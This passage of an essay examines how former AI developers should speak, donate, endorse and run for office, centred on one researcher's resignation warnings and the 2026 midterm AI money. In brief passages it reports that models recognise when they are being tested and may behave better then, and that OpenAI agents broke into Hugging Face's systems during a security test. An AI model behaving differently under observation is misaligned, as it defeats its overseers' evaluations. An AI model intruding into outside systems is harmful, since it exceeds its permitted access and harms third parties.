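| Many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" | Observation mixed with judgement | Working there until early 2026 |
| Anthropic's staff are "locked in a race to get there first" | Observation mixed with judgement | About four months there |
| American companies could agree to slow down | Political forecast | Reactions to recent incidents |
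| A "temporary ban on improving model capabilities" may be necessary | Preference | His values and his forecasts |

Only his claim about his jobs rests purely on what he witnessed. His remarks about attitudes at the two companies start from observation, but he described no meeting, decision or document that would show readers how he reached his conclusions.

"Neither company is acting responsibly" is the most misleading sentence in the thread because it sounds like an accusation of misconduct. The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. He had also told the *Wall Street Journal* that, without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people. His complaint, then, was that both companies were in the race at all. That view is defensible,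 but people who read only the thread could easily think he had watched Anthropic break its own rules.

He gave his best first-hand evidence to Axios, not in the thread. He said models now recognise when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A researcher can witness that, and outsiders can compare his account with developers' published safety reports. The behaviour matters to legislators because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards.

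He had less first-hand knowledge of safety research itself. According to Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, he moved from training models to making them safer only a week before he resigned, though he had earlier co-written OpenAI research on how neural networks work internally.

### What serving staff said the same week

Coxon's report of his colleagues' fears became much stronger when some of them spoke for themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for getting an AI far more capable than people to reliably do what its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen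 in the next few years. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Hubinger confirmed the fear but not Coxon's date of around 2030; his own forecast covers the decade to 2036. He wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he worried about what would follow once AI systems began improving themselves. His statement that Anthropic has no plan is probably the most valuable inside evidence of that week, because he runs one of the teams that would have to produce the plan. His 10% is still only a forecast, despite his position.

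Other published estimates were answers to different questions. Free Press Journal reported that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Few other outlets seem to have carried that number. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI. The survey set no ten-year limit. Its two answers are also hard to reconcile, since a specific route to disaster cannot be likelier than disaster by any route. This may be because different respondents answered the two questions, but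 the wording may also have influenced the answers as much as the evidence did.

Goldman warned that agreement among experts adds little evidence when they did not reach their views independently. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work at the company Coxon had just left and have probably read many of the same arguments. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that people at OpenAI and especially Anthropic work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He believes that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views, but he is not sure it is a majority. Marks wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones, but he gave no count either.

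The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for his claims. Lichtenberg reported that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a claim much closer to what he had seen as OpenAI's head of safety research. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to public anger about data centres. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

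### The objections of Jensen Huang and others

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the warnings more than once that month. At a conference on 10 September he called Coxon's comments "deeply untrue" and arrogant, according to an investor in attendance cited in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning As ‘Outlandish’*. He then told CBS there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he considered such predictions irresponsible and unscientific. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* reported that he also suggested the people making them had "ulterior reasons", perhaps political ones, or wanted attention.

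Huang has a point about the science, since nobody has a tested method for calculating the chance of extinction and Hubinger did not explain where his 10% came from. But "0% chance" has the same weakness and expresses far more certainty. Huang offered no evidence for his remark about other people's motives, and it fits poorly with Coxon having given up his unvested Anthropic shares. Huang also has a stake, since a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. At the same conference he defended a forecast of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure by 2030.

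Lambert's objection is more useful because it concerns the argument. The forecasts of extinction mostly depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. Lambert thinks this will speed up some work without causing runaway progress, because models remain weak at intuition and creativity and people still have to allocate resources and make decisions. He accepts that many insiders foresaw AI's progress better than he did, but he doesn't think this makes their next forecast right. He also has a stake in the debate, since he supports openly released models and fears that governments will restrict them.

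Insiders' forecasts have a mixed record. The computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Alex Turner's forecast was more accurate. Before Google signed its AI contract with the Pentagon, he predicted in an internal memo that the company would give way, while senior managers assured him that it would not. Google signed about a month later. His forecast concerned his own employer's behaviour over a few months, which is the sort of thing an insider should be able to predict.

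### Naming former colleagues

Coxon did not name the executives whose private fears he described. This protected them, but it gave readers no way to check his account and cast suspicion on every executive who had sounded calm in an interview. Turner took the opposite approach in his essay on leaving Google DeepMind.

Turner published emails and messages he had written to Google's leaders, and a generic version of his 25-page proposal for limits on military AI. He described a petition about 250 colleagues had signed but did not reproduce all of it, because he had told them it was not public. His rule was not to quote anyone's private words without permission. He summarised private conversations as briefly as he could and warned readers to discount his summaries because they could not verify them. He acknowledged that this meant leaving out material that supported his case.

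He was much more willing to name people. He criticised Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, for staying after the company signed a contract allowing "any lawful government purpose". He also criticised Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and campaigner against autonomous weapons, for not issuing a public statement when the Pentagon pressured Anthropic. He did not name two senior policy staff who, by his account, never evaluated his proposal, or a senior person who he said had worked hard to stop the deal.

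Naming Dean and Hassabis is easy to defend. Both had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, so readers can compare the pledge with what Google did without relying on Turner. Vague criticism of "leadership" would have applied equally to the person who tried to stop the contract, and nobody could have answered it.

The case against naming people is strongest for Dean. He was the only Google executive to publicly oppose the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, by signing the court brief, and Turner still criticised him at length. An executive who reads the essay may be less willing to have lunch with the next worried researcher. Turner also inferred from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean had never threatened to resign. Turner called this a guess, but Dean may have pressed hard for limits and lost, and he will struggle to correct the record if he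 cannot discuss confidential negotiations.

A reasonable practice is to name people for their public promises and official decisions, send them the passage before publication and print any reply. If fears that a colleague shared privately matter to the argument, the speaker can instead ask that colleague to state them openly, as Hubinger and Marks chose to do. If the colleague refuses, the speaker can say "two people on my team told me this", unless a confidentiality agreement forbids it, and accept that listeners will give it less weight.

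### Speaking outside one's field

Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous as AI requires a comparison with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and pretraining research does not teach anyone about either. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this kind of judgement "epistemic trespassing" in a 2019 paper of that name. Trespassers are competent in one field and judge a question in another, where they lack the evidence, the skills to assess it, or both. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer, against the findings of medical researchers.

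Ballantyne mainly worries that experts who trespass on other fields often fail to notice what they are missing. Success in a difficult subject makes people confident, and they may not know enough about the new subject to see their mistakes. He also points out that many important questions belong to several fields, so experts cannot avoid the problem by staying within their own.

On labour policy, a model trainer can say which office tasks a model completes reliably and how quickly it is improving. Whether companies will then dismiss staff depends on costs, customers, regulation and managers' habits, which economists study. In 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study of 6,000 executives, published in February 2026, in which about two-thirds said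 they used AI but most had seen little effect on their operations. This does not refute a warning about later years, but it suggests that capability and employment can change at very different speeds.

Tax policy is far from a model trainer's expertise. A former researcher who wants a new tax on AI companies may know how profitable a model is, but not who would end up paying the tax or how companies would avoid it. They are as entitled as any other citizen to argue for it, but when they do, they should leave out their former job title, for instance by saying "as a voter, I would support this", and name an economist who has studied the idea. They can speak with more authority about rules for testing models, because few people outside the companies have practical experience of that work, but former developers may know little about how regulators work.

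### Alarming language

Former developers who believe that AI could kill everyone have to decide how to say so. How people talk about this risk came into dispute in April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Investigators found a manifesto that warned of human extinction from AI and contained a murder threat. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticised both the people he called doomers and those who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* described a "fierce debate" over the language of AI safety after the attacks.

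One objection to such appeals is that they can serve to quiet critics. Lehane represents a company that gains when the public feels calmer about AI, and he told the same interviewer that the industry should better explain why the technology would be good for people. Requests for restraint also affect people unequally, because a company can restate its message in milder words, while a researcher whose whole message is that the technology may be lethal cannot. Altman and Geoffrey Hinton both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so Altman would also have broken a norm against mentioning extinction.

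The manifesto suggests that the accused man feared extinction, but it doesn't show that any particular speaker persuaded him. An idea also doesn't become false because a violent person believes it. But speakers know that a very large audience will include a few dangerous people. It is reasonable to expect them not to call individual executives murderers, to leave homes and families out of the argument, and to condemn violence without being asked. They can do all of this without lowering their sincere estimate of the risk of extinction.

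They should also give frightened people something lawful to do. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for addressing his call to action mainly to other AI researchers and leaving the public without one. Lambert worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from more likely disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and makes it easier for opponents to dismiss every safety concern as hysteria. A speaker who considers both kinds of disaster plausible can discuss them separately and express different levels of confidence in each.

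### How inside knowledge ages

Inside knowledge starts to go out of date when a person leaves, some of it much faster than the rest. A test result may describe a model that the company replaces within months. Knowledge of a company's culture probably stays accurate longer, until a crisis or a change of leadership. An account of who approved a release in 2023 stays true indefinitely, although it may be a poor guide to who makes such decisions now.

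Coxon's remarks about OpenAI show how quickly firsthand knowledge can go out of date. He left the company early in 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. His description of staff who had not absorbed the stakes may still have been accurate in September, but he had not been there to see how they reacted to these events. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model that it told reporters was significantly more powerful than any it had released. Coxon could not have known from his own work how that model behaved.

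Nobody seems to have measured how quickly such knowledge goes out of date, but a simple rule is that the speaker should use the past tense for everything technical once their former employer has released a new leading model. After about a year, they should present themselves as a well-informed outsider on the company's current practice. They should give the date in the same sentence as the claim, as in "When I left in May 2026, the team had nine days to test each model", because an editor will find it harder to cut a date from the middle of a quotation than from an introduction.

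The date someone left a developer can make their knowledge seem more recent than it is. Someone who spent their last six months on another project, or whose access ended when they resigned, should give the date they last saw what they are describing.

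## Choosing between testimony, donations, endorsements and candidacy

A former developer who has separated what they saw from what they believe still has to decide where to say it, or whether to donate instead. Much of that choice depends on the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, as Jesse Hunt, spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the November elections in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. No party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so an AI law needs support from both, and a former developer whom only one party trusts is much less useful to anyone trying to pass one.

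### Testimony, briefings and court papers

Testimony usually harms a former developer's credibility less than any other form of political activity. The committee issues the invitation, members of both parties ask the questions, and a witness who knowingly lies about something important commits a crime, even without taking an oath. Witnesses typically get about five minutes to speak but can submit a much longer written statement. That statement is the better place for dates, figures and a declaration of interests, because committee staff can quote it exactly when they draft a bill.

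One hearing rarely changes many votes, but it can put a fact on the public record or prompt a committee to demand documents from a company. Such demands matter to people with confidentiality agreements. A former researcher who can't reveal a test result can explain which tests a careful developer would run, and the committee can then ask the company for the results.

Briefings are less formal. Any member of Congress can arrange one, and there may be no transcript and nobody present who disagrees. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bipartisan Senate session on the dangers of AI for the following week, with Geoffrey Hinton among the planned guests. The article called it a hearing, but "briefing" is probably more accurate, because Sanders sat with the minority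 and official hearings are normally called by committee chairs, who come from the majority.

The host affects how other members see the guest. Sanders had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence earlier that month, so a Republican senator could reasonably have seen the session as part of the campaign for the bill. This is less of a risk for Hinton than for most, because he left Google in 2023, doesn't depend on recent inside knowledge, and presents his estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades as a forecast. A little-known former employee would do well to offer the same briefing to members of the other party and to publish the text.

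Court filings suit people who know something about a disputed fact. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked a federal court in California to consider their brief in Elon Musk's suit against the company. They argued that nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's mission and, from first-hand knowledge, that the company had used its commitment to that control to recruit staff. A judge can read such a brief in full and the other side can answer it in writing, but the judge is free to ignore it.

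Their brief also helped Musk, who owned a competitor. OpenAI raised a similar suspicion about a separate letter that former staff sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that month, when a spokesperson told Fortune that some former employees now worked at Anthropic. The group behind the letter replied that none of its ex-OpenAI signatories did. The suspicion had more basis for the brief, because one of its twelve signatories, Todor Markov, was working at Anthropic. Signatories can address such suspicions in advance by listing their current employer and any shares beside their names. Federal appeal courts require outsiders who file a brief to say whether a party wrote or paid for any part of it, but trial courts have no equivalent nationwide rule.

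In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control, and mentioned discussions with the two attorneys general, who could have challenged the restructuring in court. The former staff can't show that they caused the change, but they at least sent their letter to officials with the power to act on it.

### How money reaches a campaign

An individual may give a federal candidate's campaign up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. These direct gifts are called hard money. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2014, one person can support any number of candidates in this way. The campaign must report the donor's name, occupation and employer once the donor's gifts pass $200.

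Campaigns prefer hard money because they control it. They can hire organisers with it, and near an election broadcasters must sell candidates advertising at their lowest rates, which outside groups don't get. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer (*AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*) that candidates want enough hard money to cover their campaigns before outside groups start helping. An outside group can embarrass the candidate it supports, and the candidate can't stop it.

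A super PAC must name its donors, but they don't control its message. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns. One advertisement, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", while another, in Texas, called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". A researcher who donates because of AI may therefore fund advertisements about Donald Trump.

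The least transparent route is giving to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. It can campaign on issues, and spend on elections if that isn't its main purpose, without publicly naming its donors. It can also pass money to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit rather than its donors. Critics call this kind of undisclosed funding dark money.

Public First, the network that supports stricter AI regulation, has used this arrangement. Anthropic gave its nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million on condition that none of it went to influencing federal elections. In spring 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached super PACs through the nonprofit. That money must have come from other donors, whom the nonprofit did not name. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who had openly given the network $500,000,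 said the practice "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard, but it looks bad for a group whose main demand is that AI companies be more transparent.

Transformer credited Leading the Future with naming all its donors. The contrast had weakened by October, when The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A ruling is unlikely soon because the Federal Election Commission, which enforces these rules, needs four votes to act, and four of its six seats were vacant in October, according to Shultz's *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (2026).

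Former developers who are foreign citizens without permanent US residence may not donate to or spend money on any American election, though they may still testify. This rule excludes many people because the AI industry recruits worldwide. Former developers who personally hold a federal contract, as some consultants to government AI bodies do, may not give to candidates or super PACs while the contract is running.

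### What the 2026 money achieved

The table uses NDTV Profit's early post-election figures for the two AI networks and Musk's total. It also includes Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which served as a model for the AI groups.

| Donor or network | Purpose | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation of AI | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races undecided |
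| Public First | Stricter regulation of AI | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Fairshake | Favourable crypto regulation | $166 million | Backed winners in 86 of 93 races, by its own count |
| Elon Musk | Mostly Republican candidates | More than $445 million | Republicans lost nearly every statewide race in Texas, where he spent about $224 million |

Musk is a former OpenAI board member, so he technically counts as by far the biggest donor among former leaders. Shultz reported in mid-October that Musk had given at least $276 million since July. The later, larger figure seems to cover the whole campaign. His gifts supported Republicans generally, so they are weak evidence of what voters think of former AI developers. The Texas results come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler.

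The win rates in the table are poor evidence of influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats, so its 41 wins probably reflect its choice of races more than the effect of its money. Public First's lower rate could partly reflect a willingness to back candidates who might lose.

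Both AI networks spent most heavily in primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The largest late exception was the $4.8 million that groups tied to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points.

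A good reason to prefer primaries is that persuasion seems to work better when voters can't rely on party labels. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contacting and advertising to voters in general elections had, on average, no effect on whom they chose.

Even in primaries, the side with more money could lose. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores in New York, about twice what Leading the Future spent against him, and he lost narrowly. Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help. But they might well have won without the money, since it was a good year for Democrats and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

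Donors also got less loyalty than they might have expected. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. They also found that Leading the Future had spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. In Florida it spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. This may not trouble industry donors much, because blocking a bill takes fewer allies than passing one, but people who want new rules need legislators who will stay committed for years.

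Guardrails Alliance, the much smaller super PAC that some OpenAI staff fund, did better in November. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez in California and a Republican in Montana, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But it had also backed Bores, and two wins are too few to show that its strategy worked.

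All these totals will change when committees file their post-election reports, which are due on 3 December and cover the period to 23 November. Adding up the reports can count the same money twice, once when a committee transfers it to another and again when the recipient spends it on advertising. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* points out that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees.

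### What former staff have given

It is hard to find political donations from people who left a frontier developer and did not join another. WIRED named one former OpenAI employee among the donors to Guardrails Alliance: David Farhi, a research manager who left in the summer of 2025 after seven years.

The large gifts come from former OpenAI leaders who now work at Anthropic. *Public First*, a page on a Citation Needed site that tracks technology companies' political spending, lists $1 million from Dario Amodei in May 2026 and $400,000 from Jan Leike in June. Leike had also given more than $24,000 directly to campaigns by the end of March, according to Transformer. Both men are open about their views, but their employer may gain or lose from the laws in question.

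Federal filings don't show how much former OpenAI staff have given in total. They list only a donor's current employer, and that entry is sometimes wrong. Transformer found $17,500 in donations from someone listed as an OpenAI employee who had moved to Anthropic in 2024. A former developer who campaigns on AI should therefore publish a list of their donations, especially if they have funded a legislator whose bill they are recommending.

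Donations also leave a permanent record that opponents and journalists can search. Shultz traced the donations of Tom Brown, another OpenAI employee who left to co-found Anthropic, back to a $35 gift to Bernie Sanders in 2016. Brown's wife began giving the maximum to Republicans in April 2026, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Shultz presented the couple's giving as a convenient change of politics. People can sincerely change their minds over ten years, but a donor whose giving changes when a company's interests change should expect to be asked whether the change is sincere.

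Political support can also hurt the candidate who receives it. When Public First supported Bores, his opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires. Anthropic's staff had given him $186,000 directly by the end of March. Transformer argues that such gifts provoke less hostility than super PAC advertising, which seems plausible because voters don't see direct donations on television. But when dozens of colleagues at one company give to the same candidate, their gifts start to look like company support, even if nobody organised them. Anthropic says its employees donate "as private citizens".

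Someone who has left a company can more easily argue that a donation is personal. Fearn observed that separating personal gifts from corporate ones is harder when the donor is a company's serving president than when the donor is "a retired founder or passive investor". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after the company's staff objected. A former leader would face less pressure from staff, but one who still owns a large block of shares should declare it along with the gift.

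### A former researcher with $50,000 to give

Suppose a former researcher, an American citizen, has $50,000 in savings and wants Congress to require safety tests for advanced models. The table compares her options under the 2026 limits.

| | One candidate's campaign | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most she can give | $7,000, or $3,500 once the primary is over | All $50,000 | All $50,000 |
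| Likely effect | Pays for a few weeks of an organiser's time | Depends mostly on the size of the group | Helps fund lobbying and public education, and possibly elections |
| What the public learns | Her name, her employer and the amount | The same | Usually nothing, unless she announces it |
| Who decides how to spend it | The candidate | The super PAC's managers | The nonprofit's managers |

She could give seven candidates the full $7,000 each, for a total of $49,000. Paying friends to donate under their own names to get around the limit is a crime.

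The effect of a donation depends heavily on the size of the super PAC. Her $50,000 would have been almost 7% of the $741,778 that Guardrails Alliance had raised by the end of June 2026, but less than 0.1% of what Public First says it spent. It would make just as little difference to a large nonprofit. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gave that total at the end of June.

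Taxes may also affect her choice if her savings are in shares. A correction to Transformer's article explains that giving shares that have risen in value to a 501(c)(4) can avoid the capital gains tax she would owe if she sold them. This doesn't work for gifts to a campaign. She can't deduct any of the three gifts from her income.

The best use of the money is probably to give the maximum to several candidates in contested primaries, from both parties if she can find Republicans who support testing. She would know whom she was helping, the donations would be public, and the candidates could spend the money on what they most needed. A small super PAC would be a reasonable choice if she trusts the people who run it. The nonprofit is the worst of the three for someone who also speaks in public, because a secret gift that a reporter finds later will damage her more than an open one. She can avoid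 this by announcing the gift herself.

If she hopes to testify or to advise both parties, she may do better to keep the money out of elections. A charity that researches model testing can't campaign for candidates, and her gift to it would be tax-deductible.

### Endorsements and campaign use of one's words

Campaigns can use a former developer's words without asking. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. The next day Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, posted a video about Coxon. In July, El-Sayed had proposed a federal AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. According to Common Dreams, he said in the video that this did not go far enough and that he now supported a pause in advanced AI development.

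El-Sayed represented Coxon fairly, since Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Coxon's thread did not endorse El-Sayed, but a Michigan voter who first heard of Coxon from the video might reasonably have taken him for a Democratic activist. Politicians can also use insiders' warnings against them. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers while warning" that their own technology could cause extinction.

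A former developer can't stop a candidate from quoting a public statement. One who wants to stay out of the election can say in the statement that they aren't supporting any candidate, correct misquotations from either side, and offer both campaigns the same conversation. These steps are easier to take before the first campaign video comes out.

The best-known experiment on how an endorsement can harm the endorser concerns the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In 2021 the economist Floyd Jiuyun Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and told a randomly chosen group about the endorsement, while the others read something unrelated about the journal. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and their trust in scientists in general also fell. When offered *Nature* articles about Covid-19 vaccines, they were more than a third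 less likely to ask for them than Trump supporters who had not been told, so the journal lost readers who most needed the information. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

Supporting a policy seems to be much safer. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. Versions of the post ranged from a plain statement of a finding to a call for a specific policy. The scientist's credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear plants, and not when he called for limits on emissions from coal power plants. Which policy a scientist supports may matter more than whether he supports one at all.

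*Politicized Scientists* (2024), by Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg, examines the credibility of individual researchers rather than a journal. About 3,700 Americans rated invented academics whose social media posts ranged from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. Participants rated the politically neutral academics most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more partisan, especially among people of the opposite party.

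None of these experiments involved AI researchers, and participants who have just read about an endorsement pay it more attention than voters would. Opinion about AI also doesn't yet divide as neatly by party as opinion about Covid-19 did in 2021, which is a reason for caution because former developers still have an audience in both parties that they could lose. The findings are broadly consistent with the views of the retired officers who accepted comment on policy but were uneasy about endorsements. Someone who decides to endorse anyway can limit the damage by tying the endorsement to a particular bill and being willing to support a candidate of the other party on the same grounds.

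### Running for office and taking a government post

Candidates give up any claim to neutrality, but they do so openly. Even a losing candidate can make rivals take a position on AI. Bores told The Intercept that the money spent against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". However, a former candidate will probably find it hard to return to committees as a technical witness, because half of the members will remember the campaign.

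Will Hurd is the best-known person to have gone from a frontier developer to a presidential campaign. A former CIA officer and Republican congressman from Texas, he joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and left around the time he announced his candidacy in June 2023. He published a plan for AI policy but never qualified for a debate, and in October he withdrew and endorsed Nikki Haley. His campaign doesn't show how voters would treat a researcher who ran, because he was already a politician and he withdrew so early.

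His departure and those of two other directors that year shrank OpenAI's board from nine members to six, four of whom dismissed Sam Altman in November. A board member who leaves to run for office removes one of the few outside checks on a developer, so the company needs time to find a replacement before the campaign starts.

OpenAI said its independent directors held no equity, so Hurd's candidacy didn't raise the question of company shares, as most former researchers' would. American law would require little of them. Candidates for federal office must report their assets publicly, in ranges. Once elected, members of Congress may keep their shares and must report trades within 45 days. They almost never have to abstain from votes that affect their holdings, because the House leaves that decision to each member and doesn't treat an interest that many people share as a bar to voting.

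The rules for executive officials are much stricter. It is a crime for an official, other than the president or vice president, to take part in a particular decision that affects their own finances, unless they get a waiver or the holding is small. For shares in listed companies, now including Anthropic, the exemption generally covers holdings of up to $15,000 when the company is a party to the matter. Shares in private companies get no such exemption. Officials must also usually stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, or within the past two years if the employer gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 when they joined the government.

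Recusal, or staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, works for an official whose colleagues can take over, but it makes little sense for a legislator, whose constituents would lose their vote on the subject the legislator probably ran on. A former developer who runs for Congress should therefore promise at the start to sell their AI shares, disclose what the shares are worth, and give the date when they will be free to sell. Musk's time leading the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025 shows how not to handle recusal. The White House said he would excuse himself if a conflict arose, which left the decision to him.

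No law makes former developers wait before entering politics, and a general waiting period would waste much of what they know, since technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. The case for waiting is stronger for jobs with power over a former employer. The one-year rule already covers specific matters, such as an investigation of the company, but it may not cover a regulation that applies to every developer. An official who left a company two months earlier should probably let someone else make the final decision on such a regulation, but still explain to colleagues how the models work.

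Former developers who seek the 2028 Democratic presidential nomination will also have to sign a pledge about outside advertising if they want to appear in the party's official debates. The Democratic National Committee decided this in November 2026, according to Libnanews. The pledge covers advertisements that super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits buy to support one Democrat or attack another in the primary, but not advertisements purely about policy. When a rival campaign reports an advertisement, the committee can review it and decide whether the candidate must denounce it. A candidate from an AI company may have to denounce advertisements that former colleagues paid for, since they are likely to be the candidate's richest supporters.

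## How expectations are enforced without a professional body

Nobody has the kind of power over former developers that a political party has over candidates, whom it can require to sign a pledge before they join its debates. If a former developer hides a shareholding or presents a guess about a new model as something they saw, any penalty has to come from people who choose to stop trusting, inviting, funding or working with them. OpenAI's staff seem to have influenced the company's president in this way in June 2026, but he was still their colleague.

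### What the computing societies can do

Computing's two best-known membership societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), have codes of ethics that already contain much of what a listener might want from a former developer. Under the ACM's code, last revised in 2018, members should be open about conflicts of interest and should not speak for an organisation without its authority. IEEE members agree to disclose conflicts to the people affected and to be realistic when stating claims or estimates.

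Either society can investigate a complaint that a member has ignored its code, but the worst it can do is expel them. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) points out that software engineers need no licence, so the societies cannot stop anyone from working. Many AI researchers never join, and a member who expects a complaint can resign.

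Expulsion from a professional association does little to restrict what a prominent person can do. In December 2025, the economists' association banned Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, from membership for life over his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Summers is also a former leader of a frontier developer, having left OpenAI's board two weeks earlier. The ban keeps him from attending the association's meetings and editing its journals, but he could still testify to Congress about AI or advise a candidate on it.

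Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why AI developers are unlikely to govern themselves as doctors do. He was writing about the ethical principles for building AI that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published by then. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put patients' interests first, whereas a company's staff answer mainly to its shareholders. Doctors have also had centuries to define good practice, and revised their standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Medicine has ethics committees and other proven ways to apply principles to particular cases, and doctors who break the rules can lose their right to practise.

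Mittelstadt found none of these four things in AI development. He was discussing how people build systems, but his argument applies at least as well to politics. Two people may leave the same company, one to campaign for faster development and the other for a ban, and neither owes a duty to a client who could complain. He also warned that fear of a bad reputation restrains companies only while the public is paying attention, which is probably true of individuals too.

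### Proposals for a profession or a register

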